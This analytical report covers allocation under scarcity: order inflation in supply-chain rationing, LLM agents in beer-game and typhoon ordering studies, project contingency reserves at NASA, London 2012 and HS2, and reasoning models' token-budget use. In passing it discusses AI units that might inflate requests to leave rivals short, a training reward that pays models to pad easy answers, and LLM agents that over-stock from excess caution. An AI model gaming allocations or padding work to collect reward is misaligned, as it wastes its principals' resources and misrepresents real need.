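Under the uniform rule, a unit that needs 60 gains nothing by asking for 90. Lariviere and Cachon show that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which retailers order what they want. However, Liu (2012) finds that the rule may fail to produce honest orders when retailers also compete for the same customers. The same could happen if an organization ranked its AI units against one another, because a unit might gain by leaving a rival short.

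*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) shows that retailers will inflate their orders under a broad class of allocation rules and order truthfully under another, but that no rule that leads to truthful orders maximizes the retailers' total profit.

For example, suppose one unit needs 90 hours, another needs 50, and the centre has 100. The uniform rule gives each 50, so the first unit is 40 hours short. If the harm to each unit equals the square of its shortage, the total harm is 1,600. A linear split of 70 and 30 leaves each unit 20 hours short and halves the total harm to 800. But under the linear rule the second unit could ask for 90 and get the full 50 hours it needs, so the centre can't count on achieving the 70–30 split.

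Cachon and Lariviere also find that switching to a rule that encourages truthful orders can reduce profits for the supplier and even for the retailers, possibly because a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that encourages inflated orders. An organization that mistakes inflated requests for real need may likewise buy a larger reserve, increasing the total it holds.

Lee and colleagues suggest dividing scarce stock according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. This removes the reward for a large order, but in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), Lariviere and Cachon show that retailers then push up their sales when demand is low to earn a larger share later. AI teams whose allowance depended on last month's use would have a similar reason to waste compute hours in a quiet month.

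Another remedy is to limit how much a buyer can revise its forecast. Lee and colleagues describe contracts in which the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and must then buy the final amount. A first forecast of 100 can't become an order for more than about 150. A supplier can also publish its stock and production plans, which stops customers from hoarding against an imaginary shortage but doesn't help much in a real one.

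### What people do

In experiments, people inflate their orders much less than the theory predicts. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012) paid participants to play two retailers who shared a supplier's stock in proportion to their orders. Their paper, *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explains the smaller inflation by assuming that people don't optimize perfectly.

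People also depart from the theory in the other direction. In *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, Chen and Zhao (2015) found that people ordered less truthfully than the theory predicts when demand was uncertain. A manager therefore shouldn't expect runaway requests under a proportional rule, or perfect honesty under a rule that makes honesty the best strategy.

Some units may ask for too little. *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms* (Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz, 2022) examines retailers supplied by a central distribution centre. In ZLC's account of this research, the centre hands out all its stock even when orders total less. If it holds 100 items and two shops order 40 and 30, the proportional rule gives them 57 and 43, so a shop that fears a surplus has a reason to order less than it needs.

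### Forgetting what is already on order

A unit can also ask for too much by mistake. Suppose a shop is 20 cases below its target stock and deliveries take four days. It orders 20 extra cases on the first day. If it forgets to count them until they arrive, it orders another 20 on each of the next three days and ends up with 80 extra cases when it needed 20.

Much of the evidence for this error comes from the *beer game*, a classroom exercise developed in the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each decides how much to order from the next one up, and orders and deliveries take time. In a 1989 experiment, John Sterman estimated that players counted only about a third of what they had on order. If the shop in the example did the same, it would order about 48 extra cases.

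Lee and colleagues agree that players forget some of their orders, but argue that part of the over-ordering is rational, because players who don't know the pattern of demand can reasonably treat a jump in orders as a sign of more to come. A later experiment by Croson and Donohue, described in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), helps to settle this. Croson and Donohue told players the distribution of demand and removed rationing, batching and price changes. The bullwhip effect remained, partly because players still didn't fully count what they had on order.

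Unlike strategic inflation, forgetting what is already on order does not require a rival. Each supplier in the beer game has only one customer, so nobody can gain a larger share by ordering more than someone else. A uniform rule would not correct forgetfulness, and a reminder of what is on order would not stop a unit that inflates its requests on purpose.

### Language models in the beer game

Several research teams have replaced the human players with language models. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek and GPT models in games where agents knew the distribution of demand. They ran each line-up 32 times. Orders from all-GPT-5 teams had an average variance of 31.4, compared with 6.7 for customer demand. The average fell to 13.7 when agents could see stock levels and backlogs at the other stages. In every condition, the agents gave too little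 weight to stock they had ordered but not yet received.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B, and all five produced a bullwhip effect in the beer game. Sharing information about the other stages reduced Qwen's two scores for the growth in order swings from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. Given the same information, GPT-4o started copying its partners' orders.

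In another AIM-Bench task, a single agent restocked one product with uncertain demand and delivery times, and AIM-Bench compared its orders with the best ones in hindsight. The distance from those orders was 608 for Qwen and 467 for GPT-4.1. Qwen held an average stock of 6.8 times the demand per period and ran out in 26% of periods, while GPT-4.1 held 2.4 times and ran out in 25%. Most of Qwen's extra stock therefore gave no added protection against running out. AIM-Bench doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

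In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running a 25-week beer game 30 times per model with the same demand each time.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
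| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B, retrained on the game | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Without retraining, Qwen-3 4B still incurred 77% lower costs than student teams, and GPT-5 mini incurred 33% lower costs. But the retrained model's result shows that the original Qwen agents' costs were at least two-thirds higher than necessary. Taking the most common of 100 answers for each order didn't make the agents steadier, so random variation in single answers was not the main problem. Long and colleagues blame poor ordering policies, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting stock on order.

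A spending cap reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama. For Qwen, the paper gives the saving as 3% in one place and 22% in another. The passage with the 22% figure also reports that the cap cut the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. One version of the cap limited spending to twice total customer demand, a limit that a manager can calculate only if demand is predictable.

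Telling every agent the current customer demand saved 7% to 25% for these three models. Information about stock and pending orders helped little and often made the swings worse, unlike in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Managers should therefore test such data with their particular model before sharing it.

### Ordering before a typhoon

Joo and colleagues' November 2026 study tested four much newer models. In normal weather, the models' orders varied less than customer demand at every stage. But chains run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost 44% more than chains run by a simple ordering rule, and those run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost 77% more, mainly because they held more stock.

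The researchers then added a port between the factory and an importer, and warned all the agents of a typhoon. The first warning gave a 50% chance that the port would close for three days, and an update four days later raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The table shows what each chain did when the update was 70%, and the average cost of having the warnings. The simple rule in the table is the cheapest one tested, in which only the importer stocks up, by half the expected loss of supply.

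| Chain | Extra units ordered | Share of stock on order counted | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 7.0 | 100% | −7.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 69–90% | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 47–80% | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 52–84% | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | at most 27% | +169.4 |

Costs rose on all ten demand patterns for Opus and Sonnet, while the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. The study sampled each answer only once, so it can't separate the models' randomness from differences in demand. It tested neither a spending cap nor shared stock data.

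Sonnet took the least account of stock already on order and lost the most. Its importer even ordered more while the port was closed, and its wholesaler drained the importer's stock, which tripled the importer's backlog. Opus counted most of its stock on order but still bought the most extra stock, so undercounting doesn't explain all the excess buying. Opus seems to have prepared too much.

Retailers and wholesalers in three of the four chains also stocked up, although they don't buy through the port. Joo and colleagues compare this to shortage gaming, since these companies pulled stock away from the importer, which needed it most. But the agents had no rivals at their own stage and had instructions to minimize the whole chain's cost, so excessive caution is a more likely explanation than strategy.

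Joo and colleagues also cite a simulation closer to real rationing, in which Cui and colleagues gave language-model buyers early warnings of possible drug shortages. The warnings more than doubled stockpiling, while total supply hardly changed. But the buyers might have stockpiled as a precaution rather than to get a larger share than their rivals.

The experiments with people are a weak guide to what AI agents would do under rationing. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran nine operations management experiments with older language models in place of people. The models often reproduced the direction of human effects but not the spread of human answers, and none of the experiments was a rationing game.

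An organization could test its agents under a proportional rule and then a uniform one, keeping their needs and the scarce stock the same. Agents that inflate their requests strategically should ask for less under the uniform rule, while forgetful or overcautious agents would probably ask for as much as before. If the centre then delivered every allocation immediately, agents would have no outstanding orders to forget, so any remaining excess would come from caution.

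## Contingency and management reserve in large projects

Large engineering projects usually have written rules that divide the reserve between levels of management, so that the project manager can deal with an ordinary overrun but has to ask somebody more senior for help with an exceptional one.

### Two kinds of reserve

Many firms use terms from the Project Management Institute (PMI). A *contingency reserve* covers risks the project team has identified, such as contaminated soil on a building site, while a *management reserve* covers risks nobody identified. According to PMI's *A model to develop and use risk contingency reserve*, the project manager can typically spend the contingency reserve as risks occur, and upper management sets the management reserve.

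The two reserves are also budgeted differently. *Chapter 9. Budget and Procurement*, a textbook chapter that draws on PMI's standard, includes the contingency reserve in the cost baseline, the figure against which managers measure the project's spending. The management reserve is outside the baseline but inside the total budget. Suppose a builder has £90 million of estimated work, a contingency reserve of £10 million and a management reserve of £8 million. The baseline is £100 million and the total budget is £108 million. If the builder spends £6 million of contingency on removing bad soil, the project can still meet its baseline. The project manager needs higher-level approval to use the management reserve, and the baseline then rises by the amount released.

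American government bodies use the words differently. Training notes from the US Department of Energy (2015) describe management reserve as part of the contract budget that the contractor sets aside, so the contractor rather than the client controls it. EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, points out that federal procurement rules don't define management reserve. The rules' definition of contingency covers events with "presently known or unknown causes", which includes both of PMI's categories. Two projects that each report £10 million of contingency may therefore have quite different protection, depending on who can spend the money and what it is for.

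### How large a reserve should be

Planners can list each identified risk with its probability and cost. Suppose a project has ten independent risks, each with a 20% chance of costing £5 million. The expected cost is £10 million, but a reserve of that size is enough only 68% of the time. A reserve of £15 million is enough 88% of the time. Covering all ten risks at once would take £50 million, most of which would almost always go unused.

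Planners often add a percentage based on past projects to cover risks that nobody has listed. *The budget for the London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2007), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reproduces the Treasury's recommended ranges for this percentage. They are 2% to 24% for standard buildings, 6% to 66% for unusual civil engineering and 10% to 200% for equipment and development. These ranges are so wide that planners still have to choose the figure largely by judgement.

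A third method is to choose a percentile from a simulation of the whole project's cost. For the 32 unmanned aircraft, the agency could give the programme manager the amount with a 50% chance of covering the cost, and hold at a higher level the further $180 million needed to raise that chance to 80%. But the simulation adds up what each part of the programme needs, and the people running a part may spend its whole budget even if they need less.

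### Money allocated is money spent

Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards (2004), in *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis*, calculated how much this could matter. They assume that "money allocated is money spent", so a task with budget *b* that really needs *C* will cost

max(*b*, *C*).

Hidden earliness follows the same formula, with days instead of money.

The team applied this rule to a hypothetical engineering project with nine cost elements, such as software development and testing. Costs had a correlation of 0.6 within subsystems and 0.4 between them. The table shows how the total depends on each task's budget, in thousands of dollars.

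| Budget for each task | Sum of task budgets | Total needed for a 50% chance | Total needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed, underruns shared | – | 7,348 | 8,626 |
| 50th percentile | 7,002 | 7,692 | 8,771 |
| Mean | 7,665 | 8,071 | 8,987 |
| 75th percentile | 8,466 | 8,613 | 9,330 |

For a 50% chance of staying within budget, the project needs 17% more money if each task receives its 75th-percentile cost than if tasks can use each other's underruns. The same total also gives less protection when more of it goes to the tasks. With $8.626 million, the project has an 80% chance of success if tasks can use each other's underruns, 77% if each task receives its median cost and the project manager holds the rest, and 52% if each task receives its 75th-percentile cost.

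The difference shrinks when a project needs a very high chance of success. Above about 95%, the budget has to cover cases in which nearly every task is expensive, which leaves few underruns to lose.

A contractor who ignores the rule can exceed its bid even if no task goes over budget. In one of the team's examples, a firm bids $7.348 million, believing it has an even chance of making a profit. After winning the contract, it budgets each task at its mean cost. These budgets total $7.665 million, so the firm will exceed its bid if it spends them in full.

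Kujawski (2007), in *Dynamic Cost-contingency Management*, concludes that the project should hold the contingency and distribute it as needed, while technical staff continue to manage their own risks. This creates more work for whoever approves requests. If all nine tasks have median budgets, four or five will need extra money on average, compared with about two at 75th-percentile budgets. Slow approval could cost more than tight budgets save in underruns.

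These figures rest on the extreme assumption that tasks never return any of their underruns. Kujawski and his colleagues cite a 1990s study by the aerospace company Lockheed that named unreturned underruns as a major contributor to high costs, but they didn't measure how often tasks return money. If each task in the example returned half of every underrun, the average extra cost of using mean budgets would fall from about $780,000 to $390,000. Some of the unreturned money may also pay for a better product.

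The model also favours the central reserve because it assumes that the project manager releases only what an overrun requires. If the project manager also spent the whole reserve, the project would cost its full budget whether the margin was held centrally or locally.

### Joint confidence levels at NASA

NASA tries to keep part of the margin outside its projects' control. It simulates cost and schedule together to calculate a *joint confidence level*, the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its date. In a directive on space-flight projects, NASA told its mission directorates to plan and budget at a joint confidence level of 70% unless the responsible official approved another figure. Officials had to justify in writing any budget set at a level below 70%.

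A project is less likely to meet both its budget and its date than to meet either one. If it has a 70% chance of meeting each, and the two are independent, it has a 49% chance of meeting both. Late projects also tend to be expensive, which raises the joint chance slightly. If cost and duration are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the joint chance is about 57%, and the project needs an 80% chance on each to have a 70% chance of meeting both.

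NASA's rules let it make its public commitment at the 70% level while giving the project manager a budget as low as the 50% level. Managers above the project hold the difference. Suppose, looking only at cost, that ten independent projects each cost $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. At the 50% level, each project receives $100 million. The 70% level is about $110.5 million per project, so the agency holds about $105 million in reserve across the ten projects.

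How well that reserve works depends on whether the projects return money.

| Who holds the $105 million | What projects do with underruns | Chance that the money covers all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Return them | 95% |
| The agency | Spend them | 77% |
| The projects, $10.5 million each | Spend them | 3% |

In the last case, projects can't share money, so all ten have to stay within their own budgets. The agency gains a lot by holding the margin centrally even if no project returns unspent money, because it can still send the reserve to whichever projects overrun. But when cheap projects spend their whole budgets, expensive ones use $80 million of the reserve in an average year.

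These percentages assume that NASA's estimates are accurate, which is hard to check. At the 70% level, three projects in ten should miss their cost or date even if every estimate is perfect. Among ten independent projects, there is about a 15% chance that five or more will miss. An auditor who finds a few overruns therefore can't conclude that the policy has failed, and needs the record of many projects to tell whether the estimates were wrong or the projects were unlucky. Overruns will also cluster if the same optimistic assumption affects all the estimates.

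### London 2012

London bid for the 2012 Olympics with an estimated gross cost of about £4 billion. Individual projects had contingencies of 10% to 23.5%, mainly for changes in design, but the programme as a whole had none. In March 2007 the government set a new budget of £9.325 billion, including a programme contingency of £2.747 billion, equal to 42% of the rest of the budget.

The National Audit Office judged the new budget much sounder than the old one, but reported that officials had based the contingency on broad assessments and still needed a proper analysis of each project's risks. It also warned that a large, public contingency might influence suppliers' prices. Suppliers knew that the government had guaranteed the Games and couldn't move the opening date.

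The Olympic Delivery Authority, which built the venues, could spend contingency only after a committee of ministers released it. The government had planned to give the Authority £500 million at the start, but in June 2007 the Authority reported an immediate need for only £360 million, and the committee released that amount. Before deciding on the rest, the committee asked for estimates of how much contingency each project needed, and the Authority began calculating the sum that would give each project an 80% chance of finishing on time and within budget.

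For the first three years, this reserve was less shared than its name suggests. The National Audit Office's *Preparations for the London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2011) explains that only the Authority could use £2.509 billion of it, and the other £238 million was for security. By the end of 2010, the total had changed as follows.

| Change in the contingency | £ million |
|---|---|
| Original amount, 2007 | 2,747 |
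| Early cost pressures on the Authority | −537 |
| Later releases to the Authority, mostly for the Athletes' Village and Media Centre | −1,066 |
| Expected income from selling flats in the Village | +324 |
| Work that previously had no agreed cost or funding | −498 |
| Higher cost of the Paralympics | −29 |
| Savings on policing and wider security | +125 |
| Further cost pressures on the Authority | −92 |
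| Remaining, 2010 | 974 |

In the 2010 spending review, the government took back £751 million of contingency that the Authority no longer needed. It used part of this money for other work and put the rest into a new programme-wide reserve of £349 million. The Authority kept £387 million for identified risks, a sum it had calculated using standard methods. If it needed more, it had to compete for it with the other Olympic bodies.

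Each reserve had its own release rule. The Authority could use its £387 million to manage known risks in its own programme. The £238 million for security was available only after a significant change in circumstances, such as a greater threat to the Games. Requests for the programme-wide money had to go to a Cabinet sub-committee and then to the Treasury for approval. The exception was £50 million that the Government Olympic Executive, the team of officials overseeing the Games, could release for emergencies in 2012–13.

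The London Olympics partly contradict the rule that money allocated is money spent. The Authority had never received most of the £751 million for particular projects, so returning that money fits the rule. But when the forecast cost of policing and wider security fell from £600 million to £475 million, the government recovered the £125 million difference, which had been in that budget since 2007.

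### Where the spare money went

Most of the money not needed for construction went to running the Games. The National Audit Office's *The London 2012 Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* (2012) found about £1 billion of extra operational work that the 2007 budget had largely left out. The bid had included £29 million for venue security. The estimate rose to £282 million in 2010 and £514 million in 2012, after the number of guards required increased from 10,000 to more than 20,000. The auditors wrote that the budget could absorb this only because contingency had become available.

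A pooled reserve is supposed to let savings in one area cover overruns in another, as it did here when construction cost less than feared and security cost more. But spare money also makes it easier to agree to new spending. The organizing committee, which was meant to support itself from tickets and sponsorship, refused to pay the Authority £25 million for using the Athletes' Village. The government disagreed with the committee's reasons but gave it the £25 million anyway, because it preferred a known cost to a possible claim after the Games. As guarantor, the government would have had to cover any deficit, so it probably could not have kept refusing.

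By June 2012, the central contingency could officially pay only for key objectives whose costs "cannot reasonably be met from existing budgets", according to *London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2012), a report from DCMS, the ministry in charge. That December, auditors expected £377 million of the £9.298 billion package to remain unspent. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th July 2013* (2013) raised the figure to £528 million, equal to about a fifth of the original contingency.

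The release rules probably contributed to this. Because ministers held most of the contingency, they could move it when the Authority's forecasts improved, without persuading anyone to return money already promised to a contractor. But the rules don't explain why so much money was available. The government set the budget after redoing the estimates, and the final forecast of £8.77 billion was still more than twice the figure in the bid, which had left out most tax and security costs. The budget also allowed for construction prices to rise by 6% a year, which was probably too high because a recession began the year after the budget was set and weakened demand for builders.

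### High Speed 2

The first phase of High Speed 2, a railway between London and the West Midlands, also had reserves at two levels. In 2020 the government set a budget of £44.6 billion in 2019 prices, including £5.6 billion of contingency for the company building the line and £4.3 billion that the government kept. By late 2023, the company estimated the cost at £49–57 billion in the same prices, so even its lowest figure was above the whole budget.

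The two reserves together came to £9.9 billion, or about 29% of the remaining £34.7 billion. If High Speed 2 had received a 42% contingency, as London did, its budget would have been about £49 billion, which was just enough to cover the bottom of the company's range, so even that reserve would probably have run out.

Both projects kept part of the contingency above the body doing the work, so that alone can't explain why one finished with money left and the other didn't. The accuracy of the first estimate seems to have mattered more. A strict release rule can make a project manager look for savings before asking for help, and it can stop one contractor from using money that another needs. But when the basic work costs £14 billion more than planned, a government that refuses to release a £4 billion reserve still has to find the money, build less of the railway or stop.

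## Whether reasoning models use up their token budgets

The rule that money allocated is money spent could also apply to computing allowances. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out its working, usually called thinking, before it answers, and users pay for this text by the token. If the model lengthens its thinking to fill its allowance, an organization loses whatever margin it gives an AI unit. A generous allowance costs little if the model stops once it has an answer, because users pay only for the tokens it produces.

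Researchers use "budget" for four different things, and models respond differently to each. A *hard cap* is a limit that software enforces. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one method, in which a program counts the thinking tokens and, at the limit, allows only the marker that ends the thinking. A *requested length* is a number in the prompt that nothing enforces. With a *forced minimum*, software makes the model continue when it would otherwise stop early. A *trained length* is one that the model learned to aim for through rewards in training.

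### Requested lengths

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the most direct test, asking two open Qwen3 models to solve grade-school arithmetic problems using a given number of thinking tokens.

| Model | Tokens requested | Average tokens used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
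| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Parkinson's law predicts that a model asked for 1,024 tokens will use about 1,024. Qwen3-8B used 28% fewer and exceeded the requested length on only 15.7% of problems. When asked for 256 tokens, it exceeded that length on 82.5% of problems. Verma concludes that both models moved towards a length set by the problem.

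Quadrupling the requested length still raised token use by 70% in one model and 42% in the other, with no gain in accuracy. This partial effect resembles the one in Aronson's experiment with student talks. A run with no requested length would show whether the small request shortened the models' thinking or the large one lengthened it.

These are small models doing easy arithmetic, so more thinking would have helped them little. DeepSeek-R1, a larger open model from early 2025, used far more tokens on harder problems, but the requested length also had little effect on it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it thought for about 8,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition for strong school students, whatever number the prompt gave. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which models also tended to exceed tight limits. Requesting a length is therefore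 a poor way to control token use, but there is little evidence that a generous request causes much waste.

### Caps well above what the task needs

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave four reasoning models short management decisions to make, with three different limits on their thinking. The table shows the average number of tokens they used.

| Model | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
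|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude ran under a real token ceiling. The service that relayed the requests converted all three ceilings to the same thinking level for GPT-5.1, and nothing enforced them for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. Claude used 42% more tokens when its ceiling rose eightfold, but part of that increase may have come from long runs that the lowest ceiling would have cut short.

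A newer model left even more of its token budget unused. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to control robots. It used a median of 387 thinking tokens per turn when the limit was 4,000 per request, and 420 when the limit was 32,000.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. The questions had an unstated condition, as when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Each model's accuracy stayed within about four percentage points across all budgets. But the study doesn't report token use, and some of the budget settings had no effect. Claude's minimum was 1,024 tokens, so its two smallest budgets were the same. GPT-5.4 accepted only three levels of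 effort, and DeepSeek-R1 had no budget setting.

A used-up token budget is weak evidence that a model stretched its work to fill it, because the cap may have been too low. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), models had up to 2,048 tokens to think about each decision and could not see this limit. One model reached it 92% of the time. A model can't stretch its work to fill a limit it can't see, so this one would presumably have used more tokens if allowed.

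A token cap that is too low can waste the whole budget. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for thinking and answering combined, used all of them on thinking, and got 8.4% of the arithmetic problems right.

### Runs that never finish

Some models do use up any token budget they are given, because they get stuck. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that kept thinking indefinitely on some prompts without answering. The researchers set a limit of 32,000 tokens to stop them, and suspect that these models had too little reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

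*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that token use rose roughly in proportion to the number of items in a task until there were too many, at which point runs got stuck and token use jumped to the cap. The researchers gave four times as many tokens to 16 model configurations that had hit a cap of 8,192, and these used up the new cap at nearly the same task sizes.

Larger models can have this problem too. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had models identify one of up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs by asking yes-or-no questions. At its highest thinking level, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before it finished answering. Potash writes that a higher limit does not help because "thinking scales to fill it". This is an engineering note, not a controlled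 comparison of limits, but it resembles Parkinson's law. Potash solved the problem by using the medium thinking level.

A few stuck runs can make reasoning models seem to follow Parkinson's law. Suppose 80% of tasks finish after 10,000 tokens and the other 20% never finish. With a cap of 20,000 tokens, the average task uses 12,000. With a cap of 80,000, it uses 24,000. Average use doubles, although the successful tasks use no extra tokens. A manager who responds by cutting every run's allowance might stop some useful work, so it would be better to detect and end the stuck runs.

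### Forcing a model to continue

Forcing a model to use its full token budget shows what the drawbacks would be if its reasoning expanded to fill that budget. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) appended the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish before its budget ran out. They tested two open 32-billion-parameter models at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

On 60 competition mathematics problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On one problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but after 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198 to correct a supposed overcount. In a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

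Zhou and colleagues also report that, from about 7,000 tokens on, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their accuracy figures don't fit this. They count 43 helpful changes and 61 harmful ones between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which should have lowered accuracy, but reported accuracy rose by 1.1 points over that range. It did fall after 12,000 tokens, but only by 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. The evidence that extra thinking stops helping is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. A separate test on 198 science questions gives some evidence of harm, since accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000.

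### Training that rewards a full budget

Developers can also teach a model to fill its allowance. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, wanted a model to adapt its thinking to a given budget. Their software inserts a marker each time the model uses another eighth of the budget, and their training includes a reward for length. For an answer of length *L* that stays within a budget of *B* tokens, this reward is

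1 − ((*B* − *L*)/*B*)².

The length reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer uses the whole budget. It falls much faster above the budget than below it, reaching zero at 25% over. Length counts for 15% of the total reward, correctness for 70% and format for the remaining 15%.

Suppose a problem needs 600 tokens and the budget is 6,000. A correct, properly formatted answer of 600 tokens earns a total of about 0.88, while the same answer padded to 6,000 tokens earns 1. The model gains from padding unless the extra text lowers its chance of answering correctly by more than about 17 percentage points.

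Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this in an earlier stage of training, where the model learned from worked examples whose budgets were the answer's length rounded up to the next multiple of 50 tokens. They intended the unused tokens to teach the model to stop when it was done. But there were always fewer than 50 of them, a tiny share of a long answer's budget, so the examples also taught the model that large budgets go with long answers.

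Wen and colleagues report that, after training, the model "effectively utilizes the entire allocated length" and seldom exceeds it. On one set of mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens raised the score of a version of the model only from 83.6% to 85.2%. On harder competition problems, the same increase raised the trained model's accuracy from 16% to 29%. A reward that penalized only overruns would still keep the model within its budget, without encouraging it to pad easy answers.

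Training can also lead to long reasoning when nobody has set a target length. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, compared versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 model on simple arithmetic. The ordinary version averaged 379 tokens and got 79% of answers right. A version of the same size trained for long reasoning averaged 6,781 tokens and got 70% right.

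Further training can reduce overruns. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) counts a model as overrunning when it uses at least three times the typical number of tokens for a question. Before extra training to reason in Greek, one model overran on 98% of questions, whether easy or hard. The versions with extra training overran on 0.2% to 12% of the easy ones.

### Effort settings

Developers increasingly offer effort levels in place of token budgets. OpenAI's reasoning models accept levels from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a similar scale, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. Potash reports that Claude Opus 5 ignores token budgets and has an effort setting instead. Google is phasing out token budgets in Gemini 3, and a request that contains only the old setting runs at the default level without an error message. An organization that set a 4,000-token thinking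 budget a year ago may therefore have no such limit now. Some models from earlier in 2026 still accept token budgets, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Max, according to *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026).

Changing the effort level can affect token use much more than the unused caps did. *Exstill* cites figures showing that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced about 2.5 times as many tokens when users raised its effort from 25 to 100, and its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. Parkinson's law doesn't describe this case, because the extra work improved the answers. On easy tasks, the extra tokens may not help. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning models were no more accurate on basic arithmetic at high effort than at low.

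### Agents that stop early and agents that carry on

An agent can use its budget for actions as well as thinking. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, limited how many web searches an agent could run per question. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer hard research questions.

| Search limit | Average searches | Correct answers | Cost per question |
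|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with remaining budget shown | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. Accuracy rose by two points, which may be chance, since the highest figure has an uncertainty of 1.2 points. The agent often stopped with most of its budget unused and the question unanswered, contrary to Parkinson's law.

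The agent used more of its budget when the researchers gave it a message showing what remained. With a limit of ten, it ran slightly more searches, opened almost twice as many web pages and gave more correct answers, so the extra work seems to have been useful. But the message also told it to make the best use of the available resources, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the budget from that of the instruction.

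Agents tend to notice too late that a task is going badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for facts, repairing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model, one step at a time, and asked it to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible.

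All five models underestimated the number of tokens they still needed more often than they overestimated it, in all four settings. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their forecasts after 60% of the budget was used still rated success as possible. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping each run at the first warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some warnings were false.

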